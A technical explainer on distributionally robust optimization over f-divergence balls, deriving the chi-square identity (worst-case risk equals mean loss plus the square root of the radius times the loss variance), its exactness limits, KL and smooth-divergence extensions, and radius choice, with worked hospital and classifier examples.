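# Splitting worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball into ordinary risk and a sensitivity term, and choosing the radius

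## Worst-case risk over a ball of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization fits a model to perform tolerably well on a set of possible data sources, not only the one that supplied its training data. The modeller chooses a set of probability distributions around the training distribution, finds each candidate model's average loss on the least favourable distribution in the set, and keeps the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution came much later, in papers from 2013 and 2016. For f-divergences, a common family of distances, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss on the training distribution plus a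 term for how sensitive the loss is to a change of distribution. The size of the set determines the weight of the sensitivity term.

### Loss, risk and shift

A *loss* is a number that records how badly a model did on one example: 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, say, or the squared gap between a predicted price and the real price. Write $\ell(\theta, z)$ for the loss on example $z$ of the model with parameters $\theta$, and $P$ for the training distribution, the source from which the training examples come. The *ordinary risk* of the model is its expected loss on $P$:

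$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

We can't observe $P$ directly, only a sample of $n$ examples from it. The standard procedure is to choose the model with the lowest mean loss on that sample. This is empirical risk minimization, which we will call *average-loss training*.

Average-loss training assumes that new data will also come from $P$. *Distribution shift* is the failure of that assumption. *Lecture 5* (Namkoong and Deng, 2023) gives the example of low-income adults in Oregon and Texas, whose demographics differ, so data from one state may misrepresent the other. It also reports that small changes in setting cut the performance of leading image classifiers by as much as 11 to 14%. A low average loss can hide such weaknesses before a shift occurs. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) mentions speech recognizers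 that are inaccurate for people with minority accents, an problem that barely affects the average when such speakers are few.

For example, suppose a model reads X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 80% of the training data and hospital B supplies 20%. The model's mean loss is 0.1 on A's X-rays and 0.5 on B's, so the ordinary risk is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.5=0.18$. If B's share later doubles to 40%, the expected loss rises to 0.26, even though neither the model nor the X-rays at either hospital have changed.

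### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

To say which shifts a model should withstand, one needs a measure of how far a new distribution $Q$ lies from $P$. An *f-divergence* starts from the ratio $q(z)/p(z)$, which records how much more or less likely each example is under $Q$ than under $P$, and averages a function of that ratio:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(Z)}{p(Z)}\right)\right],\qquad f \text{ convex},\quad f(1)=0.$$

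If the two distributions agree, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The function $f$, called the generator, determines how much each departure from 1 contributes to the divergence. Because $f$ is convex and the ratio averages 1 under $P$, the divergence is never negative. Three generators matter most below. The last column gives the divergence in the hospital example, where the ratio is 0.75 for A and 2 for B.

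| Divergence | Generator $f(t)$ | From 80/20 to 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.25 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $t\log t$ | 0.105 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.20 |

The chi-square entry, for instance, is $0.8\times(0.75-1)^2+0.2\times(2-1)^2$. The same shift has three different sizes under the three generators, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the generator. The size also depends on the direction of the shift. Moving from 60/40 to 80/20 gives a chi-square divergence of about 0.17 instead of 0.25.

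Papers define some divergences differently, and only some of these differences change the values. Kuhn and colleagues write the KL generator as $t\log t-t+1$, which gives the same divergence as $t\log t$ because the ratio $t$ averages one. Namkoong and Deng write total variation without the one half, which doubles every value.

### The ball and the adversary

The *ambiguity set* contains every distribution whose divergence from $P$ is at most a chosen *radius* $\delta$. People often call it a ball, by analogy with geometry. The *worst-case risk* is the highest expected loss over the set:

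$$R_\delta(\theta)=\sup_{Q\,:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

At radius zero the ball contains only $P$, so the worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk. Worst-case risk is never below ordinary risk, because every ball contains $P$, and it can only rise or stay level as the ball grows. The model's expected loss is at most $R_\delta(\theta)$ on any distribution inside the ball, but this bound is not guaranteed outside it.

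A search over all distributions sounds hopeless, but one substitution makes it manageable. Let $r(z)=q(z)/p(z)$. Then $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell]$, and choosing $Q$ amounts to choosing the weights $r$:

$$R_\delta(\theta)=\sup_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_P[r(Z)\,\ell(\theta,Z)]\quad\text{with}\quad r\ge0,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[r]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]\le\delta.$$

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a model. The adversary, an imaginary opponent, then puts a non-negative weight on each example so as to make the weighted loss as high as possible. The weights must average one, so extra weight on one example has to come from others, and the radius is the adversary's budget. These *adversarial weights* go where the loss is high. (Hu and colleagues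 call the worst-case risk the adversarial risk.)

With a finite sample, the weights are $n$ numbers $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and the adversary maximizes $\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\ell_i$. Average-loss training sets every weight to 1. The most extreme choice puts all the weight, $r_i=n$, on the single worst example. Its divergence from equal weights is $n-1$ for chi-square and $\log n$ for KL, or 99 and about 4.6 for a sample of 100. When the radius exceeds the value for the chosen divergence, the worst-case risk is the largest loss in the sample.

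Hu and colleagues also study a more restricted adversary, which can change only the shares of groups in the data. The modeller defines the groups beforehand, by class label or by the time and place of collection. All examples in group $s$ then carry the same weight, $w_s=q_s/p_s$, the group's new share divided by its old one, and the group weights obey the same three conditions. The result is the *group-level worst-case risk*, which Hu and colleagues call the structural adversarial risk. Every change of shares is also a reweighting of examples, so for the same divergence and radius the group-level risk cannot exceed the example-level risk.

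With two hospitals, the only variable in the group version is B's new share $b$, and the chi-square condition becomes $(b-0.2)^2\le\delta\times0.2\times0.8$. At $\delta=0.25$ the adversary can raise $b$ to at most 0.4, and the worst-case risk is the 0.26 found above. In current work on language models, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same inequality to the probability that a person prefers one of two answers. The stated reason for choosing chi-square is its simple closed-form solution. Both kinds of shift can occur together. For the same sort of training, *TPO* (2026) uses one ambiguity set for the shares of groups and further sets for the prompts and preferences within each group.

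Reweighting cannot produce an example that is missing from the data. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) state in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* that whatever has probability zero under $P$ has probability zero under every $Q$ in the ball. When the ball is centered on a sample of $n$ examples, the reference distribution gives each observed example probability $1/n$ and everything else zero, so the ball contains only reweightings of the sample. For example, if neither hospital ever X-rayed a child, the worst-case risk does not account for children at any radius.

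This limit holds automatically for chi-square and KL, because their generators grow faster than $t$ and any probability placed outside the data makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, it depends on how the divergence is defined. The generator of total variation grows only in proportion to $t$, and Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, points out that under a more general definition such divergences admit distributions with new points. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) uses *popping* to describe a case whose probability rises from zero, and *suppressing* to describe one whose probability falls to zero. This report uses the definition that Kuhn and colleagues call restricted, which rules out popping for every f-divergence.

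Including new points requires a different kind of set. A ball in the Wasserstein distance lets the adversary move examples to new values, with a penalty that depends on how far they move. For that reason, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the choice of set, and not just its radius, as defining the shifts a model is protected against.

### Two reasons for wanting a ball

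People draw balls around a sample for two quite different purposes, often with the same formulas.

One purpose of the ball is to guard against sampling error. A sample differs from $P$ by chance, so a model's very low mean loss on it may come from fitting chance patterns that will not recur. The target is still the ordinary risk on $P$. Larger samples resemble $P$ more closely, so the ball should shrink as data accumulate. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) therefore uses a radius of $\rho/n$, where $n$ is the sample size and the constant $\rho$ controls the confidence level.

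The other purpose is to guard against a real change of population, so the ball represents populations on which the model may have to work. A million more X-rays from the same two hospitals would give a very precise estimate of $P$ but would not show how much the mix of patients will change, so the radius stays fixed as $n$ grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) state that the choice between $\rho/n$ and a fixed $\rho$ depends on which of these goals the modeller has. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote and say their own work addresses real change; their experiments use $\delta=0.5$ throughout.

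What counts as success also depends on the purpose. A shrinking ball succeeds if the model has lower loss on fresh data from $P$, while a fixed ball succeeds if the model still performs well on shifted data, even if it does somewhat worse on $P$. A paper that reports only one of these results has not tested the other claim.

Neither kind of ball corrects errors in the training data. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish such errors, called contamination, from sampling error and shift. Classical robust statistics tries to correct for bad data points, but an adversary who favours high losses does the reverse, so a mislabelled X-ray may well have more influence than a correct one.

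*Cross-validation* is the usual way to estimate a fitted model's loss on unseen examples. The analyst repeatedly splits the data into a training part and a validation part, fits the model on the first, evaluates it on the second, and averages the evaluations (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*). Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for least-squares regression that the result estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population. A plain cross-validated loss can therefore reveal overfitting but not a change of population.

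### One scale for the chi-square radius

The chi-square divergence comes in two scalings, and confusing them changes the radius by a factor of two. Hu and colleagues and Kuhn and colleagues use $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, the convention adopted here. Duchi and Namkoong use $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, and so do Aigner-Horev and colleagues, who call it the normalized version. To convert a radius of $\rho/n$ from a paper with the one half, multiply both sides of the condition by two:

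$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-1)^2\big]\le\frac{\rho}{n}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}\big[(r-1)^2\big]\le\frac{2\rho}{n},\qquad\text{so}\quad\delta=\frac{2\rho}{n}.$$

With $\rho=5$ and 1,000 examples, a published radius of 0.005 is $\delta=0.01$. A fixed radius $\rho$ in the halved convention likewise becomes $\delta=2\rho$.

The factor of $1/2$ is easy to omit by mistake. Namkoong and Deng use both scalings in a single lecture, and one proof leaves the $1/2$ out of the condition but keeps the 2 it would produce in the final bound, which makes the bound too loose by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

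### The price of preparing for the worst

In the hospital example, suppose a second model has a mean loss of 0.2 at A and 0.25 at B. Its ordinary risk is 0.21, worse than the first model's 0.18. But at $\delta=0.25$, where B's share can reach 40%, its worst-case risk is 0.22, better than the first model's 0.26.

The two models have equal worst-case risk at a radius of about 0.046. The first has the lower worst-case risk at smaller radii, and the second at larger radii. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare two models on two groups, but not a continuum of models on thousands of examples. That case requires a general account of what training a model for the worst case improves and what it makes worse.

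## The exact split for the chi-square divergence

The hospital example compared two models on two groups. With the chi-square divergence, the same comparison is almost as easy for any number of groups or examples, because the worst-case risk has a closed form:

$$R_\delta(\theta)=R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta\,V(\theta)}.$$

Here $V(\theta)$ is the variance of the losses under the training distribution. The first term is the ordinary risk. The second is the *sensitivity term*, which is the standard deviation of the losses times the square root of the radius. The equation is exact up to a radius that depends on the losses and is easy to calculate. Beyond that radius, the right-hand side is higher than the worst-case risk.

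### Deriving the formula

Fix a model and divide the data into finitely many *cells*. A cell can be a single example, with probability $1/n$, or a whole group, with its share of the data. Cell $i$ has probability $p_i>0$ and loss $L_i$, which for a group means the average loss within the group. Then

$$R=\sum_i p_iL_i,\qquad V=\sum_i p_i(L_i-R)^2 .$$

The adversary chooses weights $w_i$ to maximize $\sum_i p_iw_iL_i$. As before, the weights must be non-negative and average one, and they must also stay within the budget $\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)^2\le\delta$.

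Start by splitting each weight into 1 and its departure from 1. The ordinary risk comes out as a separate term:

$$\sum_i p_iw_iL_i=R+\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)L_i .$$

The weights average one, so the departures average zero. Subtracting the constant $R$ from every loss therefore leaves the last sum unchanged:

$$\sum_i p_iw_iL_i=R+\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)(L_i-R).$$

The remaining sum multiplies two lists of numbers, the adversary's departures and the losses' deviations from their mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the product of the two lists' root mean squares. The budget caps the first of these at $\sqrt\delta$, and the second is the standard deviation:

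$$\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)(L_i-R)\le\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i p_i(L_i-R)^2}\le\sqrt{\delta V}.$$

So the worst-case risk is never more than $R+\sqrt{\delta V}$. To reach this bound, the adversary must make the departures proportional to the deviations and spend the whole budget. Putting $w_i-1=c\,(L_i-R)$ into the budget gives $c^2V=\delta$, and hence

$$w_i=1+\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{V}}\,(L_i-R).$$

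These weights average one automatically. If none of them is negative, they satisfy all the conditions and the bound is the exact worst-case risk. (If $V=0$, all the losses are equal, reweighting changes nothing, and the worst-case risk is $R$ at every radius.)

Duchi and Namkoong give this derivation for a sample of equally weighted examples. Kuhn and colleagues state the upper bound in terms of expectations, so it does not require a finite number of cells. They also remark that people call the second term a variance regularizer, which is a slight misnomer because the term is a multiple of the standard deviation.

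A cell's weight depends only on how many standard deviations its loss lies above or below the mean. At $\delta=0.25$, a cell two standard deviations above the mean gets weight 2, whether it holds a tenth of the data or a thousandth. The sensitivity term grows with the square root of the radius, so doubling the term requires quadrupling the radius, and even a small radius has a noticeable effect.

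The formula reproduces the figures for the two hospitals. The first model's losses of 0.1 and 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.16, so at $\delta=0.25$ its worst-case risk is $0.18+0.5\times0.16=0.26$.

### Two classifiers compared

An example with two groups doesn't cover every case, so suppose the data contain three. Suppose also that the loss counts wrong labels, so that a group's average loss is its error rate.

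| | Share of data | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in group 1 | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Error in group 2 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Error in group 3 | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Ordinary risk | | 9% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of group errors | | 7.35% | 2.94% |

A's group errors differ from its ordinary risk by $-4$, $+1$ and $+21$ percentage points. Their variance is $0.6\times16+0.3\times1+0.1\times441=54$ squared points, so the standard deviation is 7.35 points. The smallest group contributes 44.1 of the 54 squared points.

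At $\delta=0.5$ the weight formula gives groups 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0.615, 1.096 and 3.021. The adversary cuts group 1 from 60% of the data to 36.9%, raises group 2 slightly to 32.9%, and triples group 3 to 30.2%. On that mixture A errs on 14.2% of examples, which matches $9+\sqrt{0.5}\times7.35$. B's worst-case risk is $9.6+\sqrt{0.5}\times2.94=11.7\%$. A's risk is 0.6 points lower than B's on the training distribution but 2.5 points higher in the worst case.

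The worst mixture is the same for both classifiers here because B's deviations from its mean, $-1.6$, $+0.4$ and $+8.4$ points, are exactly 0.4 times A's. Each group is therefore the same number of standard deviations from the mean under both classifiers. In general, the worst mixture differs from model to model.

### Where the formula stops being exact

The first weight to reach zero belongs to the cell with the lowest loss, $L_{\min}$. Setting that weight to zero and solving for the radius gives the condition for exactness:

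$$\delta\le\frac{V}{(R-L_{\min})^2}.$$

The limit for A is $54/4^2=3.375$, and B has the same limit because it has the same weights. At this radius the adversary has removed group 1, leaving a mixture of 37.5% group 2 and 62.5% group 3.

At a larger radius, the formula can give negative weights, which are impossible. At $\delta=5$, it gives group 1 a weight of $-0.22$, or a share of $-13\%$. An adversary can only reduce the group's weight to zero, so the true worst-case risk is lower than the formula's value.

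De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence balls*, derived the exact value for this range, having failed to find a closed form in the literature. The result concerns the lowest expected value over the ball, but reversing the signs turns it into the highest. Suppose that only the cells with the highest losses keep any weight. Let $m$ be their combined share of the training data, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss among them. Then

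$$R_\delta=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{m\delta-(1-m)} .$$

This is the original split applied to the surviving cells, with a smaller radius. Removing the other cells and scaling up the surviving ones evenly already uses up a chi-square divergence of $(1-m)/m$. The adversary can use only the rest of $\delta$ to shift weight among the surviving cells, which leaves a radius of $m\delta-(1-m)$ measured relative to them. The next cell drops out when this reduced radius reaches the limit for the surviving cells.

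For classifier A, groups 2 and 3 make up 40% of the training data. Their mean error is 15% and their standard deviation is 8.66 points, so between radius 3.375 and radius 9 the worst-case risk is

$$15\%+8.66\%\times\sqrt{0.4\,\delta-0.6}.$$

At $\delta=5$ this is 25.2%, against 25.4% by the simple formula. The difference is small because the two curves meet at $\delta=3.375$ with the same slope and separate gradually. At $\delta=9$ group 2 disappears too, leaving only group 3, so A's worst-case risk stays at 30% at every larger radius.

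| Radius | Worst mixture (groups 1/2/3) | A: true | A: formula | B: true | B: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 36.9 / 32.9 / 30.2 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 3.375 | 0 / 37.5 / 62.5 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 0 / 23.8 / 76.2 | 25.2% | 25.4% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 30.0% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 15 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 18.0% | 21.0% |

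Group 2's share rises at first and then falls. Its error rate is above the average for the whole population but below the average for groups 2 and 3, so once group 1 has no weight left, the adversary takes weight from group 2. The value given by the simple formula keeps rising, and above a radius of about 153 it gives A an error rate of more than 100%.

When a weight is negative, the correct procedure is to drop that cell and recalculate the mean and standard deviation over the remaining cells. Just setting the weight to zero and rescaling the others is not valid. For A at $\delta=5$, this gives a worst-case risk of 23.1%, which is too low because the resulting mixture has a divergence of only about 3.7, below the allowed 5.

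The worst-case risk levels off at radius $(1-m)/m$, where $m$ is the combined share of the cells with the largest loss. This radius is 9 when the share is 10%, and it is the $n-1$ found earlier when a single example has the largest loss. With only two cells, De Bock's result has no intermediate stage, so the simple formula holds until the plateau. In the hospital example, the formula is exact until the radius reaches 4, where hospital B supplies all the X-rays.

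The radius at which the formula fails depends on the low losses. A few very high losses raise $V$ without lowering $L_{\min}$, which tends to push the limit up. The limit is low when a model has similar losses on most of the data and a much lower loss on a small part. If 90% of the data has an error rate of 10% and the rest has none, the limit is only 0.11. When losses are never negative, $R-L_{\min}$ can't exceed $R$, so the formula is exact whenever $\delta\le V/R^2$, a quick check that doesn't require the smallest loss. For A, this guarantees exactness up to 0.67, which is well below the true limit but enough for a radius of 0.5. Hu and colleagues require only that $\delta$ is "not so large" for their group version of the identity, and the limit above makes that condition precise for any given set of group losses.

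The same identity appears in recent work on language models, with rewards instead of losses. *DARC* (2026) scores an answer by its worst-case average reward, which is the mean reward minus $\sqrt\delta$ standard deviations as long as no weight is negative. If the weight formula gives a negative weight, this expression is more pessimistic than the true worst case. By the paper's own formula, the outliers that can cause this are those far above the mean, because the worst case shifts weight away from high rewards. The paper instead attributes the problem to outliers far below the mean, or to a large radius.

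### Duchi and Namkoong's theorem

Anyone who has the losses can check the weights directly. A theorem is useful for a different purpose: knowing in advance, before drawing the sample, that the formula will probably be exact. Duchi and Namkoong prove one for losses that lie in an interval of length $M$. Write $\hat R$ and $\hat V$ for the mean and variance of the losses in a sample, and $\hat R_\delta$ for the worst-case risk over a ball around that sample. Converted to the scale used here, with $\delta=2\rho/n$, the first part of their Theorem 1 is

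$$\max\!\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\delta\hat V}-M\delta\right\}\ \le\ \hat R_\delta-\hat R\ \le\ \sqrt{\delta\hat V}.$$

The upper bound is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from above. The lower bound follows from the range of the losses. No loss can be further than $M$ from the mean, so no weight can be negative while $\delta\le\hat V/M^2$, and the formula is then exact. If $\delta$ is larger, $\sqrt{\delta\hat V}$ is smaller than $M\delta$ and the lower bound is zero. The lower bound is therefore positive only where the formula is already exact. The inequality also limits the error, because it implies that the formula overstates the worst-case risk by at most $M\delta$. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so does this limit, while the sensitivity term shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so for large samples the error is a small part of the total.

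The second part gives a sample size at which the formula is exact with high probability. In the 2017 conference version, Duchi and Namkoong require

$$n\ \ge\ M^2\max\!\left\{\frac{24\rho}{\mathrm{Var}},\ \frac{16}{\mathrm{Var}},\ 1\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the loss on the training distribution itself. Equality then holds with probability at least $1-\exp\!\big(-n\,\mathrm{Var}/(36M^2)\big)$. The sample has to be large for two reasons: the radius $2\rho/n$ must be small enough, and the variance in the sample must not fall far below the true variance by chance. For a loss between 0 and 1 with variance 0.05, and $\rho=5$, the theorem asks for 2,400 examples and guarantees equality with a probability of at least 96%.

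The conference version is the better source for the condition, because the journal version's theorem leaves $\rho$ out of the sample-size requirement. Duchi and Namkoong's proof in the journal version requires $n\ge44\rho M^2/\mathrm{Var}$, so the omission matters when $\rho$ is greater than 1.

The theorem suits balls that shrink as data accumulate but does not help with a fixed ball of moderate size. The first condition, in terms of $\delta$, is $\delta\le\mathrm{Var}/(12M^2)$. A variable confined to an interval of length $M$ has a variance of at most $M^2/4$, so the condition fails for any radius above $1/48$, or about 0.02, however many examples there are. This rules out the radius of 0.5 used in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

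The formula can still be exact at such radii. For classifier A, whose group errors span 25 points, the range argument guarantees exactness only up to a radius of 0.086, about a fortieth of the true limit. At $\delta=0.5$ the two-sided bound places A's worst-case risk between 9% and 14.2%, and the true value is the upper end. The bound is loose because it uses the whole range of losses. Most of that range comes from A's 30% error in group 3, but a high loss can never produce a negative weight.

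Theorem 1 also applies only to a single model chosen in advance, whereas training searches through many. Duchi and Namkoong prove a second theorem in which equality holds simultaneously for every model whose loss variance is above a threshold, which must be at least $16M^2\delta$. The guaranteed probability declines as the collection of models becomes richer. The theorem does not cover models whose loss is nearly the same on every example, because their variance falls below the threshold.

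### Why not penalize the standard deviation directly?

If the worst-case risk is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, a modeller might minimize that sum directly, without considering an adversary. Maurer and Pontil proposed a variance penalty of this kind in 2009. Duchi and Namkoong credit that work as a foundation for their own, but point out that the resulting problem is generally hard to solve because it is not convex.

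A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is then lowest overall, and efficient algorithms can find it. Many standard losses, such as the squared error of a linear model, are convex in the model's parameters. If every loss $L_i$ is convex, the worst-case risk is convex too. For any fixed weights, $\sum_i p_iw_iL_i(\theta)$ is a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients, so it is convex. The worst-case risk is the highest of these sums at each $\theta$, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds at every radius, whether or not the simple formula is exact.

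The penalized sum $R+\sqrt{\delta V}$ offers no such assurance. To see why, consider how it responds to a small change in one cell's loss:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial L_i}\Big(R+\sqrt{\delta V}\Big)=p_i\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{V}}\,(L_i-R)\right)=p_iw_i .$$

The penalized sum changes with a cell's loss at a rate equal to the cell's probability times its weight in the formula. The sum equals the worst-case risk as long as all the weights are non-negative. If a weight is negative, raising that cell's loss lowers the sum. The sum is still convex in the losses, but it may not be convex in $\theta$, even when each loss is. A convex function of several convex functions is guaranteed to be convex only if it never decreases when one of them increases.

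Two equally likely examples are enough to show the failure. Let the loss be $\theta^2$ on the first and 1 on the second, whatever the value of $\theta$. The limit for exactness is then $\delta=1$. At $\delta=4$ and for $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, the penalized sum is

$$\frac{\theta^2+1}{2}+2\cdot\frac{1-\theta^2}{2}=\frac{3-\theta^2}{2}.$$

This function has a peak at $\theta=0$, where the first loss is zero, and two separate minima at $\theta=\pm1$, where both losses are 1. The model at $\theta=0$ has the lower mean loss but gets the worse score because its losses are less equal. The true worst-case risk at this radius is the larger of the two losses, which is 1 for every $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, so it scores $\theta=0$ the same as $\theta=\pm1$.

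Duchi and Namkoong plot a similar failure for the standard deviation alone. Their loss is $|\theta-X|$, where $X$ takes each of the values $-2,-1,0,1,2$ with equal probability. The standard deviation is about 0.75 at $\theta=0$ and constant at about 1.41 for $|\theta|\ge 2$. It is therefore not convex in $\theta$, because a convex function cannot level off after rising.

Minimizing the penalized sum can favour a classifier that makes more errors. At $\delta=5$, classifier A has a penalized sum of 25.4%. Suppose its error in group 1 rises from 5% to 6% and nothing else changes. The ordinary risk rises from 9% to 9.6%, the true worst-case risk remains at 25.2%, and the penalized sum falls to 25.3%. The sum would keep falling until the error in group 1 reached about 7.7%. By then the ordinary risk would be 10.6%, with no improvement in the worst case. Minimizing the true worst-case risk never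 favours a change that only raises losses, because the adversary's weights cannot be negative.

For a neural network, neither the loss nor the worst-case risk is convex in the parameters, so false minima are no longer ruled out. But the argument about signs doesn't depend on convexity, so at a radius where the formula's lowest weight is negative, a direct penalty can still push a network towards higher losses on the cells it handles best.

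## Other divergences and the measures of spread they produce

The chi-square split has a simple closed form because the adversary's budget, like the variance, is an average of squares. Most other divergences have no such formula. For any divergence, though, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus an excess:

$$R_\delta(\theta)=R(\theta)+T_\delta(\theta),\qquad T_\delta(\theta)\ge 0.$$

This excess is the full sensitivity term, which Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) call the *ambiguity cost* in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Like the worst-case risk, it never falls as the radius grows.

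For a fixed divergence, the excess is also concave in the radius, so equal increases in radius add less and less. Because $f$ is convex, an equal mixture of the worst distributions at two radii lies inside the ball of average radius. The mixture's expected loss is the average of the two worst cases, so the worst case at the average radius is at least that high.

None of this shows how large the excess is or which feature of the losses determines it. Both questions have simple answers when the ball is small.

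### The leading term for a smooth divergence

Suppose $f$ has a continuous second derivative near $t=1$, with $f'(1)=0$ and $f''(1)>0$. Assuming $f'(1)=0$ loses no generality, because adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged. For KL, the generator is then $t\log t-t+1$.

Near $t=1$ such a generator is almost a parabola, $f(t)\approx\tfrac12 f''(1)(t-1)^2$. If the adversary doubles every weight's departure from 1, the increase in expected loss also doubles, but the divergence roughly quadruples. The excess therefore grows as the square root of the radius.

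The dual problem supplies the constant. It replaces the limit on divergence with a price $\lambda>0$ per unit, and uses a second number $c$ to enforce the rule that the weights average one:

$$R_\delta=\min_{\lambda>0,\;c}\left\{\lambda\delta+c+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{r\ge0}\big(r(\ell-c)-\lambda f(r)\big)\Big]\right\}.$$

The advantage is that the inner maximization now treats each example separately. Its value is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell-c)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(y)=\max_{r\ge0}\{ry-f(r)\}$ is the *convex conjugate* of $f$. For small $y$, $f^*(y)\approx y+y^2/(2f''(1))$. A small radius means a high price, so the argument of $f^*$ is indeed small, and substitution gives

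$$R_\delta\approx\min_{\lambda>0,\;c}\left\{R+\lambda\delta+\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-c)^2]}{2f''(1)\,\lambda}\right\}.$$

The best $c$ is the mean loss $R$, which turns the expectation into the variance $V$. The best price is $\lambda=\sqrt{V/(2f''(1)\delta)}$, and so

$$R_\delta=R+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta V}{f''(1)}}+o(\sqrt\delta),$$

where $o(\sqrt\delta)$ stands for terms that become negligible beside $\sqrt\delta$ as the radius shrinks. The corresponding weights are approximately

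$$w_i\approx1+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{f''(1)V}}\,(L_i-R).$$

This is the derivation in Gotoh and colleagues' appendix with the notation changed. Their formula for the weights leaves out $f''(1)$, so it is correct only when $f''(1)=1$. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) approaches the expansion by dividing each weight's departure from 1 by $\sqrt\delta$, so the rescaled problem has a fixed limit as the ball shrinks.

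The leading term is $\sqrt{\delta V}$ for chi-square, where $f''(1)=2$, and $\sqrt{2\delta V}$ for KL, where $f''(1)=1$. A small KL ball of radius $\delta$ therefore has about the same effect as a chi-square ball of radius $2\delta$. The hospital shift from 80/20 to 60/40 roughly fits this, with a chi-square divergence of 0.25 and a KL divergence of 0.105.

### A price instead of a limit

A modeller can also keep the price fixed and drop the radius altogether. The same steps then give

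$$\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}\approx R+\frac{V}{2f''(1)\,\lambda}.$$

This is the penalty form, and its second term contains the variance, not the standard deviation. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, state it for rewards, which reverses the sign of the variance term, and note that later terms involve the skewness and a form of kurtosis. The variance term in their 2026 paper is twice as large because that formula gives the expected loss under the adversary's chosen distribution without subtracting the penalty. Subtracting it would cancel half of the increase in expected loss.

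For a single model, the two forms are interchangeable when the ball is small, since a multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to a radius of about $V/(2f''(1)\lambda^2)$. They differ when used to compare models. Classifier A from the previous section has 6.25 times the variance of classifier B, so the same $\lambda$ corresponds to a radius 6.25 times as large for A. The penalty also depends on units. Writing losses in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies the ordinary risk and the standard deviation by 100 but the variance by 10,000, so $\lambda$ must be multiplied by 100 to leave the choice of model unchanged.

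### The KL ball in full

KL is the other smooth divergence with a convenient exact answer. The conjugate of $t\log t-t+1$ is $e^y-1$. Put this into the dual, and the best $c$ is $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, which leaves a minimization over one number:

$$R_\delta=\min_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\delta+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\right\}.$$

With $\beta=1/\lambda$, the adversary's weights are

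$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta L_i}}{\sum_jp_je^{\beta L_j}}.$$

*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) recommends finding $\beta$ by Newton's method, bisection or a grid search, and computing the sum of exponentials on a log scale for numerical stability. The calculation needs only the losses and their probabilities.

Chi-square weights are linear in the loss and reach zero for the group with the lowest loss. Exponential weights stay positive, so a KL adversary cannot remove any group completely until the radius reaches $\log(1/m)$, where $m$ is the share of the data with the highest loss. The worst-case risk levels off at that radius, which is about 2.30 for classifier A because $m$ is 10%.

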